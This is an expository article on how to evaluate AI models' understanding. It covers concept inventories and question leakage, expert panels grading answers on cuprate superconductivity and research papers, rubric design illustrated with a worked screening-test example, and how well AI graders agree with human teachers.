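Another problem is that a model may have been trained on the questions, or even the answers, from an old test such as the Force Concept Inventory, which has been in circulation since 1992. Kortemeyer and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but they thought it less likely for obscure tests and pointed out that answer keys in the scientific literature are usually printed separately from the questions.

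Leaks and potemkins are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. A leak would spoil a test even if models misunderstood things exactly as people do, because a person with a stolen answer key can also pass without understanding the material. Writing new questions fixes leaks but not potemkins, because a new question designed to expose a human misconception may still miss one that people don't have.

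Rewording old questions is a partial fix, since it stops a model from recalling the exact text but not from recognising a familiar problem. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) used a better alternative, a test on relative motion developed at the University of Trento that had never appeared online. They gave its 21 questions to three models 30 times each in December 2025 and January 2026.

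| Test taker | Average score | Questions with 100% correct answers | Questions with under 50% correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning switched off | 73% | 10 | 5 |
| 267 first-year physics students | 62% | 0 | 7 |

With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 scored about 85%. The questions were new, so memorised answers can't explain these results. Models don't seem to do well on inventories only because they have seen them, at least for this kind of physics. However, the physics was standard textbook material, and the study doesn't show how much leaks inflate scores on the older tests.

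The models' scores on individual questions were more extreme than the students'. GPT-5.2 got ten questions right every time and one wrong every time, though about 84% of students answered that one correctly. It got another question wrong in 97% of attempts when the English translation used "comoving", which physicists associate with relativity. When Tufino and colleagues changed the word to "attached", GPT-5.2 was right 80% of the time. A teacher can make a fair guess from a student's score of 73% about how the student will do on a similar question, but GPT-5.2's average would have been a poor guide to how it did on almost any single question.

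### Do models make human mistakes?

If models made the same mistakes as people, the distractors in a concept inventory would still identify conceptual errors. The evidence on whether models make the same mistakes is mixed.

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When the largest model was wrong, it picked the wrong option most popular with students 59% of the time, and the smallest did so 52% of the time. Random errors would give 33%. Models therefore choose many of the same wrong answers as students, possibly because they learned from text that people wrote.

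But a model can choose the same wrong answer as a student for a different reason. The question that GPT-5.2 always got wrong was about how velocities add when one object moves on top of another. A student who chose the same wrong option might well be confused about that, but Tufino and colleagues read the model's written reasoning and found that it had misread the drawing. A teacher who assumed the usual misconception would have tried to correct the model's understanding of velocities instead of its reading of the drawing. Most of the study's failures were of this type, and they usually led to a single wrong option, whereas the students' errors were more spread out.

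In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) started from the models' own mistakes instead. They gave five models quiz questions, vulnerable code, case studies and course projects. They then collected the answers that scored 60% or less and sorted the recurring errors into 51 misconception patterns.

Students make some of these errors too. Models confused authentication (checking who a user is) with authorisation (checking what the user may do). They also wrote that HTTPS, which encrypts the connection to a website, prevents cross-site scripting (XSS), where an attacker gets the site to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. Students likewise tend to treat encryption as a solution to every security problem. Other errors were less typical of people, such as confidently describing a "Distributed XSS" attack that doesn't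 exist.

The list shows which mistakes recur but not how common they are, and the grading was fairly subjective. Two graders who scored the same samples had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.41 on course questions and 0.42 on code, before a senior researcher settled their disagreements. Siddiq and colleagues also conclude that models do much worse on advanced tasks than on recall, but the gap was much smaller for the newest model they tested, GPT-5 mini, which averaged 93 out of 100 on the case studies. Four of the five models were older or very small, so some of the 51 patterns may already be rare. Still, a list like this could supply wrong answer choices for a test aimed at models, as interviews with students did for the Force Concept Inventory.

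### Questions that still work

A tester who can't list a model's possible mistakes in advance needs questions whose answers depend on the concept itself. The report on Ms A provides a convenient concept to try this on, which is that the meaning of a positive result depends on how common the condition is.

One approach is to test the concept on a new problem that uses none of its usual vocabulary. Suppose 20 of 1,000 student essays are copied, and a program flags 90% of copied essays and 5% of honest ones. It will flag 18 copied essays and 49 honest ones, so a flagged essay has only a 27% chance of being copied. A model that has learned to produce the term "base rate" whenever a question involves a disease and a screening test might fail to apply the concept here.

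The tester can also change the conditions. Suppose Ms A takes the test again and it is positive again. If the two tests go wrong independently, her chance of being ill rises from 2% to 28%. But if all false alarms come from a harmless substance in the patient's blood that sets off the test every time, the second result adds nothing and her chance stays at 2%. A model that multiplies the odds by 20 in both cases can use the formula but can't identify when it applies. Irrelevant changes are also useful, such as a new name for the patient or a synonym for a technical term, because the answer should stay the same. Such changes would have revealed the problem with "comoving".

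A model's predictions can be checked against outcomes, without anyone having to judge whether its explanation sounds right. For example, about 981 of the next 1,000 people who test positive in screening should turn out to be healthy, and a clinic can check this by giving them a reliable follow-up test and counting the results.

A model can also predict its own answers. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked models how an input would have to change for their answer to change. When shown the changed input, the models often didn't give the answer their own reasoning implied. For Ms A's test, the tester could ask how common the disease would have to be before a positive result made illness more likely than not. The right answer is about 1 person in 21. In separate conversations, the model should then put the chance of illness above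 half if the disease affects 1 in 15 people (59%) and below half if it affects 1 in 30 (41%).

That already checks consistency, and the same idea extends to different tasks. In *Explain-Query-Test*, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) had models explain a topic, write questions based on the explanation, and then answer them. The models were better at explaining than at answering. In the clinic, a model could calculate Ms A's chance of illness, write a report for her, and later judge the five-line report from the start of this discussion. If it calculates 2% and then approves the advice to start treatment at once, the conflict shows an error, whichever answer better reflects its understanding.

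Consistency alone is weak evidence of understanding, since a model that commits the inverse fallacy every time will give everyone the same answer, 99%. Consistency checks work best alongside questions with known answers.

A few good questions can be enough to test a person's understanding because there are few misunderstandings to rule out. For a model, no single question is decisive, so the tester has to take a sample, and detecting rare failures requires a large one. Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculated that if a system answers 100 randomly chosen questions without saying anything ridiculous, the tester can be 95% confident only that its rate of ridiculous answers is below about 3%. After 10,000 such questions, the limit falls to 0.03%, but at $10 for a person to mark each answer, the test costs $100,000, and each new version of the model needs a new test.

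To reduce the work of testing, they suggest asking for the procedure behind an answer in an unambiguous form, such as a short program. If a model writes a correct program for the chance of illness given a positive result, the tester can check it once and cover every possible prevalence, detection rate and false-alarm rate. This assumes that the model will use the procedure whenever it applies. A potemkin is a case where that assumption fails, so a correct program is not enough to make the model's next report trustworthy. The clinic would do better to run the program itself for each patient and put the result in the report.

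## What do expert panels catch, and what do they miss?

A test catches only the mistakes its writers anticipated. An expert who reads a whole answer can also notice a missing result or misplaced emphasis that nobody thought to check for. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025), leading physicists read AI answers this way, about an unsolved problem in physics.

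### Six systems and an unsolved problem

Cuprates are copper-based materials that conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures unusually high for superconductors, though the record is still about −140°C. Physicists discovered this behaviour in 1986 and have published thousands of papers about it without agreeing on the cause. A panel of 12 experts wrote 67 questions about this literature, and the research team tested six AI systems on them in late 2024.

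Four of the systems (ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5) could search the web. The other two, NotebookLM and a custom system, drew on 1,726 experimental papers, most of which the team found through review articles the experts recommended. NotebookLM is a Google product that answers questions from documents its user supplies. The custom system could also retrieve figures.

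Nine experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. They gave 0 (bad), 1 (ok) or 2 (good) for each of four qualities:

- Balance: does the answer give the competing views where physicists disagree?
- Comprehensiveness: does it cover the known experimental facts?
- Brevity: is it short and clear?
- Evidence: does it rest on trustworthy experiments and cite them?

In *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026), NotebookLM had the highest average for balance, comprehensiveness and evidence. Gemini and the custom system were also in the top three for balance and comprehensiveness. The table gives p-values for the difference between NotebookLM and each of the others. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the two systems were equally good.

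| NotebookLM compared with | Balance | Comprehensiveness | Brevity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Perplexity | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| Claude | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.011 | <0.001 |
| Gemini | <0.001 | 0.033 | 0.241 | 0.012 |
| Custom system | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.249 | <0.001 |

The two accounts of the study conflict on how succinct NotebookLM was. Guo and colleagues describe it as slightly more succinct than the web-based systems, whereas Venugopalan and Kim call it the least succinct of the six.

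Guo and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's success to its curated sources. This is plausible, because the web-based systems often cited popular articles and unreviewed papers. But NotebookLM was also told to summarise the main competing views, which the balance score rewards, and they mention no such instructions for the web-based systems. The custom system doesn't fit the explanation well either. It used the same papers as NotebookLM, yet it seems to have done worse on evidence than ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini, since NotebookLM's lead was much clearer over the custom system than over those three.

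### A correct answer with most of the evidence missing

One question was about the evidence for a quantum critical point in cuprates, a composition at which the material would switch from one phase to another at absolute zero. Some physicists think this point explains the strange behaviour of cuprates at higher temperatures.

The experts expected ten lines of evidence. NotebookLM's summary, one of the best answers, gave four:

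- Electrical resistance rises in direct proportion to temperature.
- The specific heat peaks at a particular composition.
- Electrons scatter at a rate consistent with a proposed quantum limit.
- The Hall coefficient, which describes how a magnetic field deflects the current, changes in a way that suggests a rearrangement of the electrons.

The first two are on the experts' list, and the last is close to an item on it. The summary left out evidence from quantum oscillations, ultrasound, X-ray diffraction and thermopower (the voltage that a temperature difference produces), among others.

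A claim-by-claim grader could pass all four points, and VeriScore's measure of quantity would score four more facts about resistance as highly as four new kinds of experiment. Variety matters because one kind of measurement often has several possible explanations. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the most common experiments on superconductors, including measurements of how well they conduct. A student who read NotebookLM's summary would learn some true facts about quantum critical points but couldn't judge how strong the case for them is.

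NotebookLM had access to some of the missing papers. These papers didn't mention quantum critical points by name, and the system failed to connect them with the question. Experts make the connection because they know what the experiments mean.

Another question was about the symmetry of the electron pairs that carry the current. NotebookLM correctly named the leading view, d-wave. It then added that researchers had proposed a different symmetry, s-wave, for one group of cuprates. That statement is true, so a fact check would probably pass it, but later papers in the same database had overturned the proposal. The same answer also wrongly cited neutron scattering as evidence about the symmetry, which neutron scattering doesn't measure. A claim-by-claim grader with the right source could catch that mistake.

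The panel shows what experts can notice, but its grades are a poor guide to current systems. Some members told Guo and colleagues that newer models wrote better answers. The panel also didn't grade any answers written by physicists, so we can't tell from a low score how far a system fell short of a physicist.

### A newer panel with human answers

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) included human answers in a much larger study of business decisions. Its 47 experts wrote 413 questions based on real cases, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. Two experts graded each answer without knowing its source. A model "solved" a question if its answer met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on a general rubric.

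Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of six models, solved 56.9% of the questions, and the weakest model solved 18.4%. On a subset of 33 questions, human experts' answers scored 92.4% and came first in 74% of the rankings. Of the five qualities in the rubric, the models did worst on reasoning.

This comparison favours the humans. The people who wrote the 33 human answers had also written the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. They had rewritten their questions until a small model's answer met no more than 60% of the checklist, which made the test harder for models in particular. The rankings are better evidence, because the graders ordered the answers by preference, but they cover only 33 questions.

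### Scientists reading answers about their own papers

The best person to judge an answer about a research paper is someone who wrote the paper. Martin-Boyle and colleagues, from the University of Minnesota and NASA Langley, relied on such experts throughout their study. In the first phase, two scientists asked 68 questions about their own papers and explained what was wrong with the answers. The team sorted these faults into 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis, formatting problems and system failures.

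In the second phase, ten other scientists each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. They read the answers for the first time in a two-hour session and said aloud what they thought of them. They then went through the answers again with a checklist of 34 questions based on the error patterns. These are some of the results:

| Error | Experts who noticed it unprompted | Experts who noticed it with the checklist |
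|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed main point | 8 | 1 |
| Right idea but wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Answer to a different question | 1 | 2 |
| Fabricated citation details | 1 | 8 |
| Confusion about the order of events | 0 | 0 |

The last column seems to count only experts who hadn't already noticed the error, which would explain the zero for misinterpretation. The eight for citations is slightly uncertain because the paper's text names only five of these experts.

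Experts noticed some errors unprompted that claim-by-claim graders are likely to miss. One scientist asked about the main limitations of a modelling approach. The answer discussed the heavy computation but didn't explain that it was due to the number of combinations growing exponentially. Another asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics, components that bend light by diffraction, and got a description of their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said, but it didn't answer the question.

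Citation errors were the main thing the experts missed. Only one of the ten set out to check citations, and another noticed a problem because it involved their own name. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts didn't know models often invent citation details, and that checking citations takes too long for a short session.

The checklist may deserve only part of the credit for the later finds, because the scientists always used it on a second reading and no comparison group reread the answers without it. They also found its 34 questions tiring, which would matter even more in daily use. The counts are for Mixtral, an old model.

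### How many errors do experts miss?

We can't calculate the experts' miss rate (the share of errors they overlooked) from the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, because nobody had a complete list of the errors in the answers. For example, none of the ten scientists reported confusion about the order of events, although this error had appeared in the first phase. The new answers may not have contained it, or all ten scientists may have missed it.

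One way to test what expert panels catch is to plant errors in the text they check. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, recruited PhD-level specialists to check sentences from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers already knew the right verdict for a quarter of the sentences, and four in five of those contained a planted error. Some of these errors reversed a causal claim, merged separate facts or dropped a qualifier.

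The specialists judged 60.8% of the known sentences correctly. Given the proportions, they must have misjudged between 24% and 49% of the sentences with planted errors. These errors were all in sentences the specialists had been told to check, so an error that depends on what readers infer would presumably be even harder to find.

Another way to estimate the number of missed errors is to compare two independent reviewers. Suppose one finds 10 errors, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 40% of the first one's errors. If that reviewer also found 40% of all the errors, the total is about 20:

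total ≈ (10 × 8) / 4 = 20

Together the two reviewers found 14 errors, and the overlap between their lists suggests that about 6 remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same errors. For example, if neither checks the citations, the estimate leaves out every fabricated one.

Reviewers often notice different things. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied the peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. On average, one human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points that another had made about the same paper. A second reviewer clearly adds a lot, even though not every point in a review is right or important.

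Even reference answers written by experts can be incomplete. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), researchers compared models' answers about cancer papers with a combined expert answer. They needed a separate category for information that a cancer paper supported but the experts had left out.

### Agreement, cost and non-experts

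Experts also disagree about the errors they do see. Arnal and colleagues compared how two graders ranked the same six answers, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.34, so the graders agreed on the order of about 10 of the 15 pairs of answers, while random rankings would agree on 7.5 on average. Agreement was somewhat higher when the rankings came from the checklist (0.43).

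In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts chose the better of two research reports in each of 5,651 comparisons. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and they agreed more on law and science than on the arts. In *DEER* (2025), human graders of research reports agreed with each other on 79% of comparisons, and a well-instructed AI grader agreed with them about as often.

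Experts still disagree when they assess an answer claim by claim. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts judged whether AI answers stated particular claims. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance level), was 0.53 overall, below the minimum of 0.80 that the researchers had set in advance. It ranged from 0.75 for questions about sepsis to 0.20 for immunology, although the immunology figure comes from only 16 claims.

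Clear standards seem to help experts agree. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts who hadn't helped write the standards reached an alpha of 0.83 when they sorted sources by type. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts assessed 75 add-ons for AI research agents without worked examples to calibrate their scores, and gave the same overall rating to only 28.

These disagreements matter most when judging a single answer. In *There are significant differences among artificial intelligence large language models*, 16 experts graded five models' answers about green chemistry. The models' average scores ranged from 7.15 to 8.41 out of 10, and each model's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5. Averaging many grades can rank the models, but a single grade of 7 could easily have gone to either the best or the worst model.

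There is little direct evidence about non-experts. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts and non-experts rated AI analyses of cancer data, and agreement was poor within each group. The two experts' ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two kinds of analysis the study compared. The sample was very small, so this doesn't show that experts are no better than non-experts.

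Familiarity with the specific topic seems to matter. In *ReviewScore* (2025), annotators with AI research experience judged peer reviews of AI papers, and most disagreements involved annotators whose work was far from the paper's topic. A reader with no background in the field would probably do worse, particularly at noticing omissions. One of the NASA scientists worried that people who hadn't read a paper closely would never know that an answer had ignored a whole section.

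Good panels are expensive. Arnal and colleagues used more than 4,000 hours of expert time, which would cost over $400,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Each grader took about five hours per question to assess six long answers, or 50 minutes per answer. In Kim and colleagues' study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 individual criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes each. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues note that one claim in a research report can take hours to check, and that a report may contain hundreds.

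### Blinding, independent grading and discussion

Blinding hides who or what wrote an answer, so that graders don't favour a system they like or mark down anything written by AI. It doesn't always work, because a system's style can identify it. NotebookLM set out its answers on superconductivity under headings such as "Perspective 1", so a physicist who had used it might have recognised it.

In independent grading, experts record their verdicts before they talk to each other. This keeps the first or most senior speaker from influencing the rest and makes disagreement visible. The panel then needs a way to settle disagreements. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* left them to a senior expert, which is quick but makes the result depend on that person's blind spots. In *AquiLLM* (2026), an astronomy group agreed on its reference answers in its regular research meetings.

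A vote is another option, but it works badly when most people share a misconception. In the 2014 study of a problem like Ms A's, 14 of 61 respondents (23%) gave the right answer. Suppose a panel consists of three people drawn at random from such a group:

- The chance that at least two are right is 3 × 0.23² × 0.77 + 0.23³, or about 13%.
- The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.77³, or about 54%.

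A majority vote would therefore do worse than asking one person. But more than half of these panels would include someone who knew the answer, and discussion gives that person a chance to explain it.

In open discussion, a confident head of department can outweigh a junior statistician who has a better argument. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to reduce the influence of status while keeping the exchange of arguments. Experts answer separately and give reasons. A facilitator circulates a summary without names, the experts revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing much.

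Suppose five doctors put Ms A's chance of disease at 99%, 95%, 95%, 20% and 2%. The doctor who said 2% points out that only 99 of 5,094 people with a positive result are ill. In the next round, the others can check this calculation without knowing whose it is. If all five had said 95%, they would have seen only that everyone agreed, and would probably have become more confident. People may also move towards the middle of the group just to fit in, so agreement at the end doesn't prove the answer is right.

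### Combining experts with claim-by-claim graders

Experts and claim-by-claim graders each catch some errors that the other misses. The NASA scientists readily noticed both misinterpretations and missed main points, but they rarely checked citations, which a program can compare with a library catalogue. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest automating checks of citations, page and table numbers, and notation, and leaving synthesis and missed main points to experts. Mathematicians can divide the work similarly by having a computer check the steps of a proof, so that they need only check whether it proves the right theorem.

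The order of the two checks probably matters. An expert who has already seen "supported" verdicts may read the text less critically, so it seems safer to have the expert write down an overall judgement first. For the report on Ms A, the expert would state how likely she is to be ill before looking at the verdicts on the five lines.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested a closer form of cooperation, in which AI agents checked the claims that specialists had already judged and had to give evidence whenever they disagreed with the recorded verdict. The specialists then decided which side had the better case. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the known sentences rose from 60.8% to 90.9%.

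The rise in accuracy is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the specialists contributed, because accepting every verdict from a good agent would also have raised accuracy. The procedure reviews only disagreements about individual sentences, so it could miss the error in the report on Ms A.

The expert also needs to understand the concept at issue. The physicians' results in Hefter's study suggest that a panel of only clinicians might approve Ms A's treatment, so a panel should also include someone who knows how to interpret screening tests.

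### Few experts, shared assumptions and old results

Guo and colleagues say that only a few people in the world could answer their questions at the required level. That also makes it hard to find graders who are independent of the study. Some of the leading experts on cuprates co-wrote the Guo paper, and all 16 graders in the green chemistry study co-wrote that one.

People with the same training may share its mistakes. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to trace which explanations of superconductivity highly cited papers had supported since 1950. One explanation, based on vibrations in the material, dominated until the discovery of cuprates, which superconduct at higher temperatures than the usual form of that explanation could account for. A panel in 1985, before that discovery, would probably have marked down an answer that took superconductivity at such temperatures seriously,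 and adding more graders from the same field wouldn't have helped.

Experts on cuprates disagree so much that Cheng and colleagues found complete consensus hard to reach even among themselves. This makes grading harder, but a whole panel is less likely to overlook the same objection than it would be in a field where everyone agrees.

Panels also take so long that their results can be out of date on publication. The final version of the superconductivity study appeared in March 2026, about 15 months after the systems had answered the questions. The questions and rubric are still usable, but someone has to grade each new set of answers. Kim and colleagues had their scientists assess reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were available by the time they published in May 2026. They had turned the scientists' judgements into an automated test so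 that they wouldn't have to repeat the 469 hours of work for each new model.

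## Can AI graders judge an answer as a whole?

Kim and colleagues automated their test by having a model grade. A model can read a whole answer, so in principle it could detect a missing result or a bad inference, as the physicists and the NASA scientists did. It is also much cheaper than a panel. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) paid about 30 cents to have GPT-5.5 review a psychology paper.

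### Three designs

In the simplest design, the model reads the question and the answer and gives one overall score, such as 7 out of 10. The model can take account of order and emphasis, which is why a small model that read whole stories beat FActScore on MontageLie. But readers can't see from a score of 7 what is wrong, and the same model may give the same answer a 5 the next time. Averaging several scores reduces this random variation. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) raised accuracy on a standard test of graders from 72.3% to 85.8% by combining averaging with criteria written for each type of task. But averaging can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. When Litvak ran the same models three times on the same papers, they found no additional errors in the repeat runs.

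The second design gives the model a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test on financial tasks, the correlation between a model's grades and experts' grades rose from 0.20 without the rubric to 0.63 with it. This increase probably overstates the rubric's benefit. Someone without financial expertise wrote the no-rubric prompt, and the experts had also used the rubric, so some of the agreement may come from following the same instructions.

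In the third design, the model writes a critique before it gives a score. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires each critique to include evidence that someone else can check, such as a counterexample or a contradiction. "Only 99 of the 5,094 people who test positive are ill" would meet this requirement because a reader can redo the calculation, but "The reasoning about Ms A is weak" would not. A critic may also object that an answer leaves out steps needed to verify it, so this design is better suited to finding omissions than a list of claims is.

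Many graders combine the designs, for example by explaining their view of each criterion before they award the points.

### Splitting an answer by criterion

A rubric grader is given the whole answer but scores it in parts. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes converting an instructor's rubric into "atomic criteria", much as FActScore converts a text into atomic claims. The grader scores the answer on each criterion and adds up the points. If the rubric's author didn't foresee an error, no criterion covers it and the answer loses no points for it.

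*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test from OpenAI, includes 60 research problems from physics, chemistry and biology. A specialist wrote a 10-point rubric for each problem, and at least two other experts reviewed the problem. The rubric's criteria must be independent of each other and specific enough to mark as pass or fail. An answer succeeds if it earns at least 7 points, so it can miss three one-point criteria even if those criteria contain the central idea.

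GPT-5 grades the answers. Its instructions are to make no judgements of its own and to treat the rubric as "the gold standard", even if the answer seems correct and the rubric seems wrong. This rule makes scores more consistent and prevents GPT-5 from replacing a specialist's view with its own mistake. It also leaves GPT-5, which was one of the models tested, less room to favour its own answers. But it means GPT-5 has to ignore any serious error that the rubric doesn't cover.

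Rubrics and answer keys can also be wrong. Three of the 45 expert rubrics in *FinAutoRubric* (2026) contained an error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked six physics tests. In one, CMT-Benchmark, they had to correct the question or reference answer for 29 of the 50 problems and drop another problem. GPT-5.6-Sol's score then rose from 61% to 87% with the same grader. The physics tests compare final answers and don't use rubrics, but an error in a rubric would also mislead a grader that must treat it as correct.

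Even a thorough rubric may check that something is present without checking that it serves its purpose. *Into the Unknown* (2026) compared rubric grading with experts' reviews of research papers. The rubrics covered 97% of the major weaknesses that the experts named, but the AI graders agreed with the experts on only about 80% of those. Coverage was worst for the papers that the experts criticised most. One paper compared its method with several earlier ones, and the AI grader gave it credit for this. The expert agreed that the comparisons were there but objected that they didn't explain why the new method was designed the way it was. The graders were GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so newer models haven't removed this problem.

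Graders can also misapply a clear criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a rubric that required a report to use only information from 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro overlooked older evidence in a report and passed it because the report stated that time frame.

### A rubric for Ms A

Suppose the clinic asks a model to explain Ms A's positive result and grades the explanation with this rubric, at 2 points per line:

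1. States how common the disease is.
2. States how often the test detects the disease and how often it gives a false alarm.
3. Explains that a positive result can be wrong.
4. Estimates Ms A's chance of being ill.
5. Recommends a next step.

This answer earns 10 out of 10:

> The disease affects 1 person in 1,000. The test detects 99% of cases and gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people. A positive result can therefore be wrong, but Ms A has a 95% chance of being ill and should start treatment at once.

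The answer gets her chance of illness wrong by a factor of nearly 50. The fourth criterion requires an estimate but not a correct one, and no criterion connects the recommendation to the estimate. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates both faults, a criterion so vague that a wrong answer passes and a missing criterion that leaves an error unchecked. A grader with GPT-5's instructions would have to give full marks even if it had calculated the 2% itself.

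Changing the fourth criterion to "gives a chance of about 2%" would catch this answer but not a memorised 2%, so a better rubric also asks for the reasoning and for the effect of symptoms:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Derives a chance of about 2% from the three figures, by any valid method | 4 |
| Explains why the same result would mean more if Ms A had symptoms | 3 |
| Recommends a next step and justifies it given that chance | 3 |
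| Tells Ms A that she is probably ill | Total capped at 2 |

The faulty answer now scores zero. The cap applies to answers that do the calculation and then ignore it. An explanation could derive the 2%, discuss symptoms correctly and still tell Ms A that she is probably ill. Without the cap, it would score 7, which counts as a success in FrontierScience. *SoK: Grading Open-Text Legal Answers* (2026), a different survey from the *SoK* on fact-checking, recommends both changes for law exams: giving credit for arguments instead of bare results, and defining the most serious errors in advance.

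The words "by any valid method" are there because a rubric can also be too narrow. In *Rubricon* (2026), a model added criteria by comparing answers with an expert's, and the new criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices. A rubric based on the table of 100,000 people might similarly penalize a correct answer that multiplied odds instead.

The repaired rubric still depends on an author who knows how people misread screening tests, just as a good distractor does. For less familiar subjects, the author can test the rubric on deliberately wrong answers first. It also helps to ask the grader to list any serious error the criteria don't cover, without changing the score, for a person to review. This restores some of the overall judgement that the rubric removed, along with the risk of false alarms.

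### Agreement with teachers

AI graders can match people closely on total marks. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested AI graders on a practical computer-science exam that 570 students had taken and two people had marked independently. The best AI grader, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of the two human marks by 1.64 points out of 35, while the two people differed from each other by 2.61 points.

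The comparison somewhat favours the model, because an average of two marks is less noisy than a single mark. If human graders' errors are independent, equally large and roughly bell-shaped, a third person would differ from the average by about 2.61 × √(3/4), or 2.26 points, which is still more than the model's 1.64. Habibullah and colleagues also tested the model as a third grader, and it did better than a human.

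This accuracy can drop when the instructions change. Habibullah and colleagues told the graders to be harsh, to award the minimum defensible score and never to give partial credit for work that didn't run correctly. With these instructions, 14 of 17 open models (models that anyone can download and run) had an average error of at least 8 points, and three of them gave almost everyone zero. The commercial models became harsher but remained usable. On a second exam with 1,038 students, the same instructions made ten open models less accurate and seven more accurate, because those seven had been too generous before and the harshness happened to offset their error. The harsh wording barely affected five small open models after light training on about 3,900 marked answers.

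Agreement on total marks doesn't show that a grader has identified what a student misunderstood. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared instructors' grades with those of three inexpensive models on 3,041 student answers to computer-science questions. The models' totals correlated with the instructors' at about 0.8. The models also gave separate scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology, but these correlated with each other at 0.82 to 0.99. Some correlation is natural, because students who cover a topic well probably also reason about it well, but at 0.99 one score adds almost no information to the other. The instructors gave no sub-scores for comparison.

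The written comments differed more. Instructors pointed out a misconception in 15% of their comments, and in 31.5% of those on the weakest answers. The models did so in only 5% to 7% of theirs, whether the answer was weak or not. They mostly listed what was missing and suggested improvements. Zhao and colleagues identified comments about misconceptions by searching for words such as "incorrect", a crude method, and the models' comments were less than half as long as the instructors'. Even so, a student who misunderstood something would often have received a reasonable mark and no explanation of the mistake.

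### Finding an error and still giving a high score

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, had four models grade 224 high-school students' answers to 14 mathematics problems, using a step-by-step rubric. Depending on the model, 26% to 49% of the scores differed from the expert's by at least 2 points. When a second person regraded 50 of the answers, none of their scores differed from the expert's by that much.

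In one answer, the student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x, when the correct expression is sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro labeled this a "Major Error" but awarded 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave 2. Gemini credited the later steps for following logically from the wrong function, even though it flagged that one of them reached the right value only by coincidence. Another student had to prove that a sequence was geometric but checked only the first few terms, then made a mistake in a sum. Gemini identified both problems and gave 10 points, while the expert gave 5.

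Many teachers give credit for sound work after an early slip, so part of this gap is a disagreement about marking policy. The gap matters more when people see only the score, because a grader might write that the report on Ms A ignores how rare the disease is and still give it 8 out of 10. Mao and colleagues tried telling Gemini to verify the solution first, but the share of scores off by at least 2 points rose from 29% to 35%.

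Other studies also found that models notice a problem without acting on it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* examined 50 falsified definitions that Claude Opus 4.6 had accepted. In 62% of them, the model's explanation had touched on the flaw and dismissed it. *RPCBench* (2026) gave models recommendation requests containing faulty premises. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses, the model's reasoning identified the faulty premise but the final answer didn't mention it. People who use AI graders should therefore read the critique as well as the score, and a cap like the one in Ms A's rubric helps ensure that a serious error affects the score.

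### Tests with planted errors

Planted errors, like those Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues used with specialists, test AI graders more directly. The test must also include sound texts, because a grader that rejects everything will find every error.

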